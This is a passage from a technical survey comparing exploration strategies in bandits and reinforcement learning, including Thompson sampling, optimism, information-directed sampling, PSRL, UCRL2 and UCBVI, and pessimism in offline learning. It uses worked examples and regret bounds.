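Widening now has a Bayesian interpretation. In *Frequentist Regret Analysis of Gaussian Process Thompson Sampling via Fractional Posteriors*, Roy, Jaiswal and colleagues (2026) consider choices from a continuous range, such as the temperature of an oven, with a prior over whole curves relating the setting to the reward. A fractional posterior raises the likelihood of the data to a power $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, so that each observation counts as only a fraction of one. If the player also divides the prior variance by $\alpha$, the posterior mean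 stays the same and the posterior variance is divided by $\alpha$. Choosing $\alpha=1/4$ doubles the standard deviation, which is the same as widening by a factor of two.

This makes widening look less arbitrary, since discounting the data is a familiar precaution when the model is in doubt, but it doesn't remove the drawback. For very smooth curves, Roy and colleagues prove regret of order $\sqrt T$ up to logarithms, close to the best possible. For a standard class of rougher curves with one setting to adjust, their bound grows like $T^{0.67}$, while the best possible rate is $T^{0.58}$. With five settings and the same degree of smoothness, their bound grows at least in proportion to $T$, so it gives no useful guarantee.

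## When do both Thompson sampling and optimism explore badly?

The traps in the previous section caught players using Thompson sampling, but not optimists. Both explore badly when playing an arm that can't be the best would show which arm is. A player using Thompson sampling never plays such an arm. Neither does an optimist, because its upper bound lies below some other arm's.

### Two examples of missed information

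Russo and Van Roy (2017), in *Learning to Optimize Via Information-Directed Sampling*, give an admittedly contrived example. There are 100 ordinary arms. One of them, arm $\theta$, always pays 1, and the others always pay 0. The player thinks each is equally likely to be the one that pays. An extra arm always pays $1/(2\theta)$. It never pays more than ½, so it is never the best arm, but a player who gets 1/14 from it can work out that arm 7 is the best.

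A player who starts with the extra arm has an average regret of about 0.97 and makes no further mistakes. An optimist and a player using Thompson sampling both try the ordinary arms one after another, and each failure rules out only one arm. They fail 49.5 times on average, each failure adding 1 to their regret. With $K$ ordinary arms, their average regret is $(K-1)/2$, while the regret from starting with the extra arm stays below 1. The extra arm also has the higher expected reward in the first round, 0.026 against 0.01 for an ordinary arm, so a greedy player would choose it and find the best arm at once.

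The second example is a simple case of a sparse linear model, in which only a few of many features matter. Here exactly one of $d$ features matters, and the player can test any group of them. Testing a group of $s$ features earns a reward of $1/s$ if the group contains the right one and 0 if it doesn't. The best arm is the right feature on its own, which earns a reward of 1, so an optimist and a player using Thompson sampling both test single features and need a number of tests proportional to $d$.

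Testing half the remaining candidates at once is much faster than testing them one at a time, and has the same immediate expected reward. With $n$ candidates left, a group of $s$ gives a reward of $1/s$ with probability $s/n$, so every group has an expected reward of $1/n$. Each test of half the candidates halves their number, whatever the result, so the player finds the right feature in $\log_2 d$ tests. With 1,024 features, this takes ten tests and the regret is about 9, compared with an average of about 511 when testing features one at a time.

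### The information ratio

To measure what the player learns, Russo and Van Roy use the entropy of the best arm. If arm $a$ is best with probability $\alpha_a$, the entropy is

$$H=\sum_a\alpha_a\ln\frac1{\alpha_a}.$$

It is $\ln K$ when $K$ arms are equally likely to be best, and zero once the player is certain. Let $\Delta_t$ be the expected regret in round $t$ and $g_t$ the expected fall in entropy from that round's result. The information ratio is

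$$\Psi_t=\frac{\Delta_t^2}{g_t}.$$

In the first round of the example with 1,024 features, every test has an expected regret of 0.999. Testing one feature lowers the entropy by 0.0077 on average, which gives a ratio of 129. Testing half of them lowers it by $\ln 2=0.69$, which gives a ratio of 1.4.

A low ratio guarantees low regret over the whole game. Suppose $\Psi_t$ never exceeds $\lambda$, and let $H_1$ be the entropy under the prior. Since $\Delta_t=\sqrt{\Psi_t}\sqrt{g_t}$,

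$$\text{BayesRegret}(T)\le\sqrt{\lambda}\;\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^T\sqrt{g_t}\le\sqrt{\lambda T\;\mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^T g_t}\le\sqrt{\lambda H_1T}.$$

The middle step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. The last step holds because entropy starts at $H_1$ and can't go below zero, so the expected decreases in entropy sum to at most $H_1$.

For Thompson sampling with $K$ arms and rewards between 0 and 1, the ratio is at most $K/2$. Let $\delta_{ab}$ be the change in arm $a$'s expected reward if the player learned that arm $b$ is best. The expected regret $\Delta_t$ is $\sum_a\alpha_a\delta_{aa}$, and by a standard inequality the information gained is at least $2\sum_{a,b}\alpha_a\alpha_b\delta_{ab}^2$. By Cauchy–Schwarz, the terms with $a=b$ alone sum to at least $2\Delta_t^2/K$, which gives the bound.

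Bayesian regret is therefore at most $\sqrt{KH_1T/2}$. With ten arms and 10,000 rounds, the bound is no more than 339, compared with 9,600 from the earlier argument based on upper confidence bounds. In a linear bandit, $d/2$ replaces $K/2$.

### Information-directed sampling

Russo and Van Roy's alternative, information-directed sampling, minimises the ratio $\Psi_t$ in every round. The player computes each arm's expected regret and information gain, then plays the arms with the probabilities that give the lowest ratio. This minimum is never higher than Thompson sampling's ratio, so every bound derived from that ratio also applies to information-directed sampling. With this rule, the player picks the extra arm in the first example above and tests half the features in the second.

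The player never has to randomise over more than two arms. If we plot information against regret, all the arms in an optimal mixture lie on one straight line, and a mixture of the two arms at its ends can match the regret and information of the full mixture. A computer can therefore go through every pair of arms and find the best probabilities for each pair.

Suppose one arm succeeds half the time, and the player knows this. The other succeeds 75 per cent of the time with probability 0.2 and 25 per cent of the time with probability 0.8. The known arm has an expected regret of 0.05 and gives no information. The uncertain arm has an expected regret of 0.20 and gives some information $g$. If the player chooses it with probability $q$, the ratio is

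$$\frac{(0.05+0.15q)^2}{qg},$$

which is lowest at $q=1/3$. Thompson sampling would try the uncertain arm one time in five.

A single success would raise that arm's expected success rate only from 0.35 to 0.46, so the known arm would still look better. A player who values a result only if it changes the next greedy choice would never try the uncertain arm. Under information-directed sampling, a result has value if it makes the player more certain which arm is best, even if it takes several such results to change the choice.

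Information-directed sampling counts only information about which arm is best. For example, if a website can display any number of products, the best policy is to display them all and let the customer choose. A player who valued knowing the customer's full ranking would hide the favourite to discover the second favourite, then hide that too. Information-directed sampling gives the player no reason to do this, because the best display is already known.

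Russo and Van Roy compared the rules on standard problems, where Thompson sampling and optimism already do well. The first two columns below are for ten unrelated arms over 1,000 rounds, and the third is for 30 arms described by five features. All figures are average regret over 2,000 trials.

| Rule | Success or failure | Normal rewards | Linear bandit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information-directed sampling | 18.0 | 58.4 | 29.2 |
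| Thompson sampling | 28.1 | 69.1 | 38.0 |
| Bayes-UCB | 22.8 | 63.8 | 32.9 |
| UCB with bounds from theory | 130.7 | 157.6 | 58.7 |
| Tuned UCB | 36.3 | 53.8 | 29.1 |

(In the last two columns, a cheaper measure based on variance replaces the fall in entropy, and the tuned UCB has the width that did best on the same problem.)

With normal rewards, the worst 5 per cent of runs had a regret of at least 158 under information-directed sampling and at least 127 under Thompson sampling, a difference the averages don't show. Information-directed sampling is also much slower. In the success-or-failure problem with ten arms, each decision took 0.011 seconds, compared with 0.000025 for Thompson sampling. With 70 arms, it took 0.19 seconds, compared with 0.00003, because its computation grows with the square of the number of arms. That is tolerable for a clinical trial, but probably not for a busy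 advertising system.

### The End of Optimism

In the revealing-arm example, the player knew from the start that the useful arm wasn't the best. Lattimore and Szepesvári (2016), in *The End of Optimism?*, showed that the same problem arises when the player discovers this during play. They studied linear bandits with a finite number of arms and normal noise of variance 1, and worked out the lowest regret that any consistent policy can have in a fixed world as $T$ grows. It is $c\ln T$, where $c$ is the solution to

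$$\min_{n\ge0}\ \sum_a n_a\Delta_a\quad\text{subject to}\quad a^\top\Big(\sum_b n_b\,bb^\top\Big)^{-1}a\le\frac{\Delta_a^2}{2}\ \text{ for every inferior arm }a.$$

Here $\Delta_a$ is how far arm $a$'s mean is below the best arm's, and $n_a\ln T$ is the number of times the player pulls arm $a$. The constraint requires the player to estimate every inferior arm's mean precisely enough to rule that arm out. For unrelated arms, this reduces to the Lai–Robbins bound.

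Optimism and Thompson sampling can both be arbitrarily far from this rate. Suppose the true parameter is $\theta=(1,0)$ and there are three arms:

- The best arm, $(1,0)$, has a mean of 1.
- The near-best arm, $(0.99,0.02)$, has a mean of 0.99.
- The bad arm, $(0,1)$, has a mean of 0.

The player pulls the best arm in most rounds, so they soon know the first component of $\theta$. The near-best arm would be better only if the second component were above 0.5, and the bad arm measures that component directly. Ruling out 0.5 takes about $8\ln T$ plays of the bad arm, with a regret of 1 each. The near-best arm's reward includes only 0.02 times the second component, so 2,500 plays of it give as much information as one play of the bad arm. At a regret of 0.01 each, those plays add up to a regret of 25.

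An optimistic algorithm stops playing the bad arm once that arm's upper bound falls below 1. Even with the tightest safe bounds, this happens after about $2\ln T$ plays, a quarter of the number needed. The rest of the information has to come from the near-best arm, which adds about $150\ln T$ to the regret. Thompson sampling also plays the bad arm too little, because draws that rank it first soon become very rare. If the near-best arm's mean were 0.999 and its second component 0.002, the lowest possible regret would still be about $8\ln T$, but the optimistic algorithm's would be about $1{,}500\ln T$.

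This is compatible with linear UCB's near-optimal worst-case regret, because the worst-case problem changes with the horizon. The difference also matters only in a long game. Over 10,000 rounds, a player who always chose the near-best arm would lose only 100, while the formula for the best policy, $8\ln T$, already gives 74. Over a million rounds, the formulas give about 110 for the best policy and 2,100 for the optimistic one.

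Lattimore and Szepesvári also gave a strategy that reaches the best rate. The player tries a few arms to get rough estimates, uses them to calculate how often to play each arm, and goes back to UCB if later results contradict the estimates. They call it "extraordinarily naive" and don't recommend it for practical use. *Indexed Minimum Empirical Divergence-Based Algorithms for Linear Bandits* (2024) tests more practical rules, which compare estimated gaps with uncertainty. In simulations of this example, they did much better than linear UCB and Thompson sampling, and one did about as well as a version of information-directed sampling that achieves the best long-run rate.

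### Too many arms for the time available

When the horizon is short and there are very many arms, trying to find the best arm can be a mistake. *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (Russo and Van Roy, 2018) considers an enormous number of arms, each of which always gives the same reward. The player's prior for each arm's reward is uniform between 0 and 1. Some untried arm is almost certainly better than the best one found so far, so a player using Thompson sampling tries a new arm in nearly every round and gets an average reward of 0.5. An optimist does the same, since every untried arm might give a reward of 1.

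The player would do better to satisfice, or settle for something good enough. Suppose they discount the future at $\gamma=0.99$, which gives an effective horizon of about 100 rounds, and keep the first arm that gives at least 0.9. They lose about 5 in reward during the ten or so rounds it takes to find that arm, and about another 5 from keeping it, since it gives 0.95 on average. The total regret is about 10, compared with 50 for Thompson sampling. Even a greedy player, who keeps the first arm that gives more than 0.5, loses only about 25. In general, Thompson sampling's discounted regret is $1/(2(1-\gamma))$, while a player who satisfices with the right threshold can keep it below $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma}$.

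Satisficing Thompson sampling extends this to noisy rewards. The player draws a value for each arm they have already tried and plays the earliest one whose draw is within a tolerance $D$ of the best possible value. If no draw is that close, they try a new arm. With $D=0$ this is ordinary Thompson sampling.

The information-ratio argument explains the gain. Identifying the best of $K$ equally promising arms requires $\ln K$ units of information, which grows without limit as $K$ increases. Identifying the first arm with a reward of at least 0.9 requires only about 3.3 units, however many arms there are. But the player may then lose up to $D$ in every later round, so a patient player should choose a smaller tolerance.

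Russo and Van Roy also simulated 400 advertisements over 50 rounds. Each advertisement's value depended partly on two features it shared with others and partly on its own quality. Satisficing Thompson sampling earned 1.21 per round on average, against 0.67 for ordinary Thompson sampling. A version that satisficed but ignored the shared features earned 0.79.

### New products in an online shop

Baek, Dinev and Lykouris (2026), in *Optimal Exploration of New Products under Assortment Decisions*, found a problem where Thompson sampling explores too little and optimism too much. An online shop can display only a few products at a time. Each product $i$ has a weight $w_i$, and a customer buys it with probability

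$$\frac{w_i}{1+\sum_j w_j},$$

where the sum covers the products on display and the 1 stands for buying nothing. Every sale earns 1. Nobody knows a new product's true weight until someone buys it and leaves a review, which reveals the weight exactly. Before then, customers treat it as having a fixed starting weight.

Baek and colleagues prove that it is best to display a new product with the most popular established products in the other places, even though displaying it alone would bring its first review soonest. If the starting weight is $\tilde w$, an average of $1/\tilde w$ customers buy nothing before the new product's first sale, whatever else is on display. The popular products lengthen the wait only by the number of customers who buy them.

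Now suppose the shop has two display places, two established products with weights 0.9 and $2q$, and two new products. Each new product has a true weight of 1 with small probability $q$ and 0 otherwise, and a starting weight of $q$. The best policy displays one new product beside the stronger established product until somebody buys the new one. That takes about $1.9/q$ rounds, or 190 if $q=0.01$. The new product replaces only the weaker established product, so the shop loses little per round and its total regret stays bounded however small $q$ is.

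Under Thompson sampling, the shop displays a new product only when it draws a weight of 1 for that product, which happens with probability $q$. The customer then buys it with probability less than $q$. Both events have to happen in the same round, so the first review takes on the order of $1/q^2$ rounds, or about 9,500 if $q=0.01$. Matching the probability of being best is usually enough exploration in an ordinary bandit, because every play produces a result. Here most displays produce no review, and Thompson sampling doesn't display the product more often to make up for that.

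A shop that uses optimism gives each new product a weight equal to some upper quantile of the prior, which can only be 0 or 1. At 0, it never displays the new products. At 1, it displays both of them and removes the popular product, so it sells almost nothing until one of the new products gets a review. Baek and colleagues' bounds imply that when $q=0.001$, regret is at least 110 for Thompson sampling and at least 154 for optimism, but at most 24 for the best policy. The first two bounds grow in proportion to $1/q$ as $q$ shrinks. These results assume an unlimited horizon. If the shop had only a short time to sell, it might do best never to display the new products.

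## Which rule does better when actions have delayed consequences?

In a bandit, the player faces the same arms in every round, whatever they chose before. But in many problems, a choice also determines what the player can do next. A driver who takes the wrong exit can't go back and choose again, and the best route may begin with several slow turns. The player has to follow a plan like this to the end to find out whether it works.

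### States, policies and episodes

The standard model for these problems is the Markov decision process (MDP). At every step, the player is in one of $S$ states and chooses one of $A$ actions. The action earns a reward and moves the player to state $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$, which depends only on the current state $s$ and the action $a$. In the episodic version, the player returns to the start after every $H$ steps, so $K$ episodes contain $T=KH$ steps.

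A policy specifies an action for every state and step. Its value is the expected total reward from following it, from a given state and step to the end of the episode. A player who knows the MDP can find the best policy by working backwards from the last step. If $V_{h+1}(s')$ is the highest possible value from step $h+1$ onwards, then

$$V_h(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{h+1}(s')\Big],$$

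where $r(s,a)$ is the average reward and the value after the last step is zero. Regret is the gap between the value of the best policy and the value of the policy the player followed, added up over all episodes. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, it can't exceed $HK$.

### PSRL and UCRL2

Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning (PSRL), which Malcolm Strens proposed in 2000, is Thompson sampling applied to whole policies. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced UCRL2, its best-known optimistic rival. In every episode, the player takes these steps:

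| Step | PSRL | UCRL2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draw one MDP from the posterior. | Form the set of all MDPs that fit the record well enough. |
| 2 | Find the best policy for that MDP. | Find the MDP in the set and the policy that together give the highest value. |
| 3 | Follow the policy to the end of the episode. | Follow the policy to the end of the episode. |
| 4 | Update the posterior. | Update the observed frequencies. |

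A convenient prior for PSRL is the Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta distribution to more than two outcomes. After each move, the update again just adds 1 to the count for the state the move led to.

For UCRL2, someone has to decide what fits "well enough". In the version for fixed-length episodes that Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, describe, the set contains every $P'$ with

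$$\sum_{s'}\left|P'(s'\mid s,a)-\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\right|\le 4\sqrt{\frac{S\ln(SAHK/\delta)}{n(s,a)}}$$

for every state and action. Here $\hat P$ is the observed frequency, $n(s,a)$ is the number of times the player has tried the action in that state, and $\delta$ is the allowed probability that the set ever misses the true MDP. Searching through all these MDPs sounds hopeless, but Jaksch and colleagues found a neat way to do it. They let the planner choose the transition probabilities as if they were part of the action, which turns the whole set into one larger MDP.

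In the original UCRL2, which has no fixed episodes, the player keeps a policy until the number of times they have tried some action in some state has doubled, and then computes a new one. With probability at least $1-\delta$, regret is at most $34\,DS\sqrt{AT\ln(T/\delta)}$. The diameter $D$ is the average time the fastest policy takes to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where this takes longest. A finite diameter means that the player can always recover from a mistake. Jaksch and colleagues also proved that any algorithm has regret of at least $0.015\sqrt{DSAT}$ in some MDP, which left a gap of order $\sqrt{DS}$ between the two bounds.

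### Exploring for many steps in a row

The usual test of exploration is a chain of $N$ states. The player starts at the left end, moves left or right at each step, and gets a reward only at the right end. An episode has just enough steps to get there, so a single step to the left means failure. Until the player finds the reward, all their estimates are zero and both actions look equally good. An epsilon-greedy player therefore moves at random, and Belomestny and colleagues show that the first success takes on the order of $2^N$ episodes. With 20 states and 19 steps, a player moving at random reaches the reward once in 524,288 episodes on average.

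Now suppose that each step to the left gives a reward of 0.01. The player knows how the moves work, but thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance of a reward of 1 at the right end. Going left throughout earns 0.19, more than the expected 0.10 from going right, so a greedy player never finds out whether the reward at the right end exists. Nor does a pessimist, but an optimist goes right in the first episode. A player using PSRL draws a world with that reward in one episode out of ten on average, and in that episode goes right 19 times in a row and finds out whether it exists.

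If the player drew a new world at every step instead, they would reach the end only by drawing a world with the reward 19 times in a row, which has probability $10^{-19}$. Even if they gave the reward a probability of one half, redrawing at every step would be no better than tossing a coin at every step. The best plan in any plausible world never mixes left and right, although each action is the best one in some plausible world.

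### The case for sampling

In *Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?* (2017), Osband and Van Roy argue that PSRL should do at least about as well as any optimistic algorithm of the usual kind. Let $M$ be the true MDP, $M_k$ the one the player drew or optimistically selected for episode $k$, and $\pi_k$ the best policy in $M_k$. Write $V_M(\pi)$ for the value of policy $\pi$ in $M$, and $\pi^*$ for the truly best policy. The regret of the episode is

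$$\big[V_M(\pi^*)-V_{M_k}(\pi_k)\big]+\big[V_{M_k}(\pi_k)-V_M(\pi_k)\big].$$

For an optimist, the first bracket is at most zero as long as the confidence set contains the true MDP. Under PSRL it averages zero, because the drawn and true worlds have the same distribution given the record. The second bracket is the amount by which the player overrates their own policy. The optimist's proof limits it by the width of the confidence set. Under PSRL, the player never computes such a set, but the true and drawn worlds both probably lie inside it. Each can differ from the optimist's imagined value by about the width of the set, so the limit at most doubles. If the optimist's regret bound is $f(T)$ with $\delta=1/T$, then

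$$\text{BayesRegret}_{\text{PSRL}}(T)\le 2f(T)+2.$$

This result applies even to optimistic algorithms that are impossible to run in practice or have not been designed yet. But it compares PSRL with the *bound* on an optimistic algorithm's regret, and the actual regret may be much lower. It also holds only on average over a prior, which has to be correct.

Optimism can also overestimate rewards because it sets a separate confidence bound for each state. Suppose the player's first action leads at random to one of 100 states, half of which pay 1 and half 0. After 10,000 episodes, the player has seen each state about 100 times. If they assume that rewards have noise of variance 1, each estimate has a standard deviation of about 0.1. An optimist who adds two standard deviations to every state's estimate expects an average reward of 0.7, although the true average is 0.5. The errors in the 100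 estimates mostly cancel out, so their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, and an upper bound of 0.52 would have been high enough.

The separate bounds form a box in 100 dimensions, and the plausible combinations fill a ball inside it. The optimist chooses a corner of the box, which is $\sqrt{100} = 10$ times as far from the center as the ball's surface. In general, this excess is of order $\sqrt S$, and separate optimism at every step of an episode contributes another factor of $\sqrt H$. PSRL avoids this without any special design, because each draw sets the values of some states too high and others too low.

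An optimistic algorithm could use the ball instead of the box, but for linear bandits, finding the most optimistic point of such a set is NP-hard in general. Osband and Van Roy therefore suspected that any optimistic algorithm as efficient with data as PSRL would be too hard to compute, though they had proof only for the bandit case.

### Simulations on the chain

Osband and Van Roy tested their predictions on chains of 2 to 100 states, with an episode length equal to the number of states. They used ten random seeds and up to ten million episodes per run. Going right at every step was the best policy, and every other policy had an expected reward of zero. They defined learning time as the number of episodes before average regret per episode fell to 0.1.

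They compared PSRL with UCRL2, adapted to fixed-length episodes, and with "Gaussian PSRL", in which the player adds independent normal noise to every estimated value instead of drawing a world. Based on the theory, they expected learning times to grow like $N^5$ for UCRL2, $N^4$ for Gaussian PSRL and $N^3$ for PSRL. The results matched these powers almost exactly, so doubling the length of the chain multiplied the learning time by about 32, 16 and 8 respectively. Both sampling methods found the best policy in every run.

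These chains weren't drawn from PSRL's prior, and Osband and Van Roy chose them to be hard, so the results go beyond what the Bayesian theorem guarantees. The results also didn't depend much on tuning. Shrinking the confidence sets to as little as a hundredth of their size sometimes helped, but it didn't change how learning time grew with $N$. With the tightest sets, some runs never settled on the best policy. On a ten-state chain, PSRL still worked well when its priors were changed by several orders of magnitude. It did poorly only when the player updated their beliefs about rewards too quickly.

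Earlier work had suggested that a player does better by drawing several worlds and acting on the most favourable values than by drawing one. Osband and Van Roy found almost no difference. They think the earlier comparisons were misleading because the player drawing one world at a time drew a new one at every step.

### The optimists' reply

The simulations show that PSRL beats UCRL2, but UCRL2 was not the best that optimists could do. In the same year, Azar, Osband and Munos (2017), in *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, introduced upper confidence bound value iteration, or UCBVI. The player takes the observed frequencies $\hat P$ at face value and adds a bonus to each action's value:

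$$Q_h(s,a)=r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{h+1}(s')+b(s,a),$$

with $Q_h$ capped at $H$ and $V_h(s)=\max_aQ_h(s,a)$. In the simpler of two versions, the bonus is $7H\ln(5SAT/\delta)/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$. The player works backwards through the episode and then follows the policy with the highest values.

This removes the extra $\sqrt S$ because the player needs to know only one number, the expected value of the next state, instead of $S$ separate probabilities. Suppose an action leads to any of 100 states with equal probability and the player has tried it 100 times. The absolute errors in the 100 frequencies add up to about 0.73, which could shift the expected value by up to $0.37H$. For any fixed set of values between 0 and $H$, the standard error of the expected value is at most $0.05H$.

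The second version of UCBVI removes the extra $\sqrt H$. Its bonus depends on how much the value of the next state varies, instead of assuming that it could vary by $H$. The value can't vary that much at every step, because a player who has already lost most of the episode's reward can't lose much more. The variances of the steps add up to the variance of the episode's total reward, which is at most of order $H^2$, whereas assuming a variation of $H$ at every step would give a sum of order $H^3$.

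With this version, regret in a fixed world is of order $\sqrt{HSAT}$ up to logarithms, which is the minimax rate when the same transition probabilities apply at every step. It takes about as much computation as solving one known MDP. The player doesn't have to search over plausible MDPs, because the values it computes need not be the best values in any single one of them. This removes the computational obstacle that Osband and Van Roy expected.

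However, for a problem with 20 states, 2 actions and 20 steps per episode, and a 5 per cent chance of the bound failing, the bound of Azar and colleagues becomes useful only after the player has completed more than 60 billion episodes. Before then, it exceeds the maximum possible regret.

The bound also contained logarithms that the lower bound lacks, partly because the bonus includes a logarithm of the horizon that never shrinks, however often the player tries an action. *Closing the Log Gap* (Zamir, Boone and colleagues, October 2026) replaced it with a bonus modelled on MOSS, in which the logarithm shrinks as the number of tries grows, and proved the minimax rate without logarithmic factors for a large enough number of episodes. The smaller bonuses sometimes leave the player's value estimates below the true values, so this algorithm, the first to reach the exact rate, is not strictly optimistic.

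### Minimax regret for unmodified PSRL

The factor-of-two theorem covers only optimistic algorithms that choose a world from a confidence set, so it doesn't extend UCBVI's bound to PSRL. PSRL needed a separate proof, which took nine more years to find.

Osband, Van Roy and Russo (2013) gave PSRL's first regret bound in *(More) Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Posterior Sampling*, using confidence sets like those of UCRL2. Osband and Van Roy (2017) removed a factor of $\sqrt S$ from the bound, but only for Dirichlet priors that are independent across state-action pairs. In 2023, Ahmadreza Moradipari and colleagues allowed the transition probabilities to change from step to step, under further assumptions about the prior. In September 2026, Goo and Hong proved in *Minimax-Optimality of Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* that unmodified PSRL reaches the minimax rate under any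 prior.

| Result | Transition probabilities | Prior | Order of Bayesian regret, ignoring logarithms | Excess over minimax rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osband and colleagues, 2013 | same at every step | any | $S\sqrt{AH^3K}$ | $\sqrt{SH}$ |
| Osband and Van Roy, 2017 | same at every step | independent Dirichlet | $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ | $\sqrt H$ |
| Moradipari and colleagues, 2023 | may change | independent steps, further conditions | $\lambda H\sqrt{SAK}+T_0$ | up to $\sqrt H$, plus $T_0$ |
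| Goo and Hong, 2026 | may change | any | $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$ | none |

In the third row, $\lambda$ is at most $H+1$ and $T_0$ is an initial loss; both depend on the prior. The second and fourth rows have the same formula but apply to different problems. If the probabilities can change from step to step, the player has about $H$ times as much to learn, which raises the minimax rate from $\sqrt{SAH^2K}$ to $\sqrt{SAH^3K}$. With 100 states and 25 steps, the 2013 bound is 50 times the minimax rate for its problem, and the 2017 bound is 5 times.

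All these proofs start from the amount by which the value of the player's policy in the drawn world exceeds its value in the true one. This amount is a sum of single-step errors. The main part of each error is $(P_k-P)V_k$, the difference in the next state's expected value when the drawn world's transition probabilities $P_k$ replace the true ones $P$, with the drawn world's values $V_k$ used in both cases. Because $P_k$ and $V_k$ come from the same draw, their errors can be correlated. Guarding against this with a bound that holds for every possible $V_k$ adds a factor of $\sqrt S$.

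Goo and Hong use the observed frequencies $\hat p$ as a common reference and split the error into three parts, where $V$ holds the best values in the true world:

$$(P_k-P)V_k=(P_k-\hat p)V_k+(\hat p-P)V+(\hat p-P)(V_k-V).$$

Each of the first two parts pairs a world's probabilities with that same world's values. The true values are fixed, so by ordinary statistics the observed frequencies give nearly the right expected value. Given the record, the drawn world has the same distribution as the true one, so it fits the frequencies equally well. Only the third part needs the stronger protection.

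That part contains $V_k-V$, the difference between the drawn and true values, which tends to shrink as the player learns. Goo and Hong limit how much this difference can vary over an episode in terms of the step errors and the regret itself. If $x$ is the total error, the result has the form $x\le a+b\sqrt x$, which implies $x\le 2a+b^2$. The extra $\sqrt S$ is in $b$, so it affects only a term that grows with the logarithm of $K$. Up to constants and logarithms, the final bound is

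$$\sqrt{SAH^3K}+S^2AH^2.$$

With 20 states, 2 actions and 20 steps, the first term exceeds the second after about 320,000 episodes. Before then, the bound is further from the best possible one.

"Any prior" includes priors under which events in one state are evidence about another, as they often are in real problems. Goo and Hong also treat MDPs in which $d$ unknown numbers at each step determine all the transition probabilities. For these MDPs, they prove regret of order $d\sqrt{H^3K}$, again the minimax rate up to logarithms, assuming the player knows the rewards.

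Both theorems assume that the player can draw exactly from the posterior and solve the drawn MDP exactly. They also bound only Bayesian regret, not regret in a fixed MDP.

### Guarantees in a fixed world

Modified versions of PSRL do have guarantees in every fixed world. In *Posterior sampling for reinforcement learning* (2017), Agrawal and Jia had the player draw about $S$ samples from a widened posterior for each action tried often enough, then plan with the most favourable combination. For actions with less data, the player used a simpler optimistic rule. The paper reported a regret bound of order $D\sqrt{SAT}$ for long horizons, which would have improved on UCRL2 by a factor of $\sqrt S$, but the journal version, *Optimistic Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), gives only $DS\sqrt{AT}$, the same order as UCRL2.

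For episodes of fixed length, OPSRL, which also combines posterior sampling with optimism, reaches the minimax rate in every fixed world, up to logarithmic factors. The modified versions of PSRL therefore match UCBVI's worst-case rate, but they give up the single, unaltered posterior draw that made PSRL attractive.

### Approximate posteriors

In large problems, drawing exactly from the posterior is usually impossible. Randomised least-squares value iteration (RLSVI) instead adds random noise to the estimated rewards before each episode, with more noise for actions the player has rarely tried. The player then finds the best policy for these noisy rewards and follows it throughout the episode. Equivalently, the player can add noise to the recorded rewards and fit the values by regression. This version needs no explicit model of the world, so it also works with neural networks. Osband, Van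 Roy and colleagues (2019) tested several such algorithms in simulations in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*.

With enough noise, the player's values are optimistic with probability at least about 16 per cent in every episode, as long as the estimated model is reasonably accurate. But that much noise weakens the worst-case guarantee. For 20 states and 20 steps, the first worst-case regret bound for RLSVI is about 1,800 times the minimax rate, ignoring constants and logarithms. Giving rarely tried actions the highest possible value reduces the bound to about 90 times the minimax rate.

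The noise has to be so large because independent errors make some steps of a long plan look better and others worse, so they cancel out. SSR, a later version, draws one random number $z$ for the whole episode and adds $z\sigma(s,a)$ to every reward, where $\sigma(s,a)$ measures the uncertainty about that action. The player is then optimistic for the whole episode if $z$ is positive and pessimistic if it is negative. This reduces worst-case regret to the minimax rate, up to logarithmic factors. As with redrawing worlds on the chain, the improvement comes from keeping the same random draw throughout an episode.

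Another common substitute for the posterior is an ensemble. The player trains several value estimates, each on its own noisy copy of the record, and picks one at random to follow for a whole episode. The player therefore sticks to one plan for long enough to complete the chain, but the ensemble may not preserve the probabilities of rare worlds. Suppose the player in the chain example believes the reward has a 10 per cent chance of existing, and fills an ensemble with ten draws from their beliefs. There is a 35 per cent chance that none of the draws includes the reward. In that case the player never goes right, and sees nothing that gives them a reason to try, unless they replace some of the ten with new draws. With 50 draws the chance falls to 0.5 per cent, but a reward with a prior probability of 1 per cent would still be missing from the ensemble 61 per cent of the time. Goo and Hong's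 theorem doesn't cover ensembles, because its proof requires the drawn world and the true world to have exactly the same distribution.

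## Why is pessimism favoured when no new data can be gathered?

In offline learning, the player studies a fixed record of past choices and results, then commits to one arm or one policy and cannot revise the choice. For example, a hospital may have years of treatment records but no permission to experiment on its patients. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* adds that such problems are hard to simulate because the patients are part of the environment.

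Exploration has no value when no new data can be gathered, because anything the player might learn comes too late to use. As in the task of guessing the colour of a light, all that matters is whether the current choice is good. This removes the reason for favouring uncertain arms. It also removes the main objection to pessimism, which is that it can keep a player on the worse arm for ever in online learning.

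### One well-tested arm and a hundred others

Suppose a record covers 101 arms. One has succeeded in 700 of 1,000 plays, and its true success rate is 0.7. The other 100 have a true rate of 0.3, and the record contains a single play of each. About 30 of those plays succeeded, so about 30 bad arms have a perfect record. With uniform priors and bounds two standard deviations wide, the scores are:

| Score | Well-tested arm | Bad arm that succeeded | Bad arm that failed |
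|---|---|---|---|
| Raw average | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Upper bound | 0.73 | 1.14 | 0.80 |
| Posterior mean | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Lower bound | 0.67 | 0.20 | −0.14 |

A player who goes by the lower bound picks the good, well-tested arm, while one who goes by the raw average or the upper bound picks a bad arm. A player who makes one draw from each posterior almost certainly picks a bad arm too, because the well-tested arm would win only if all 100 other draws fell below about 0.7, which has a probability of less than one in a billion.

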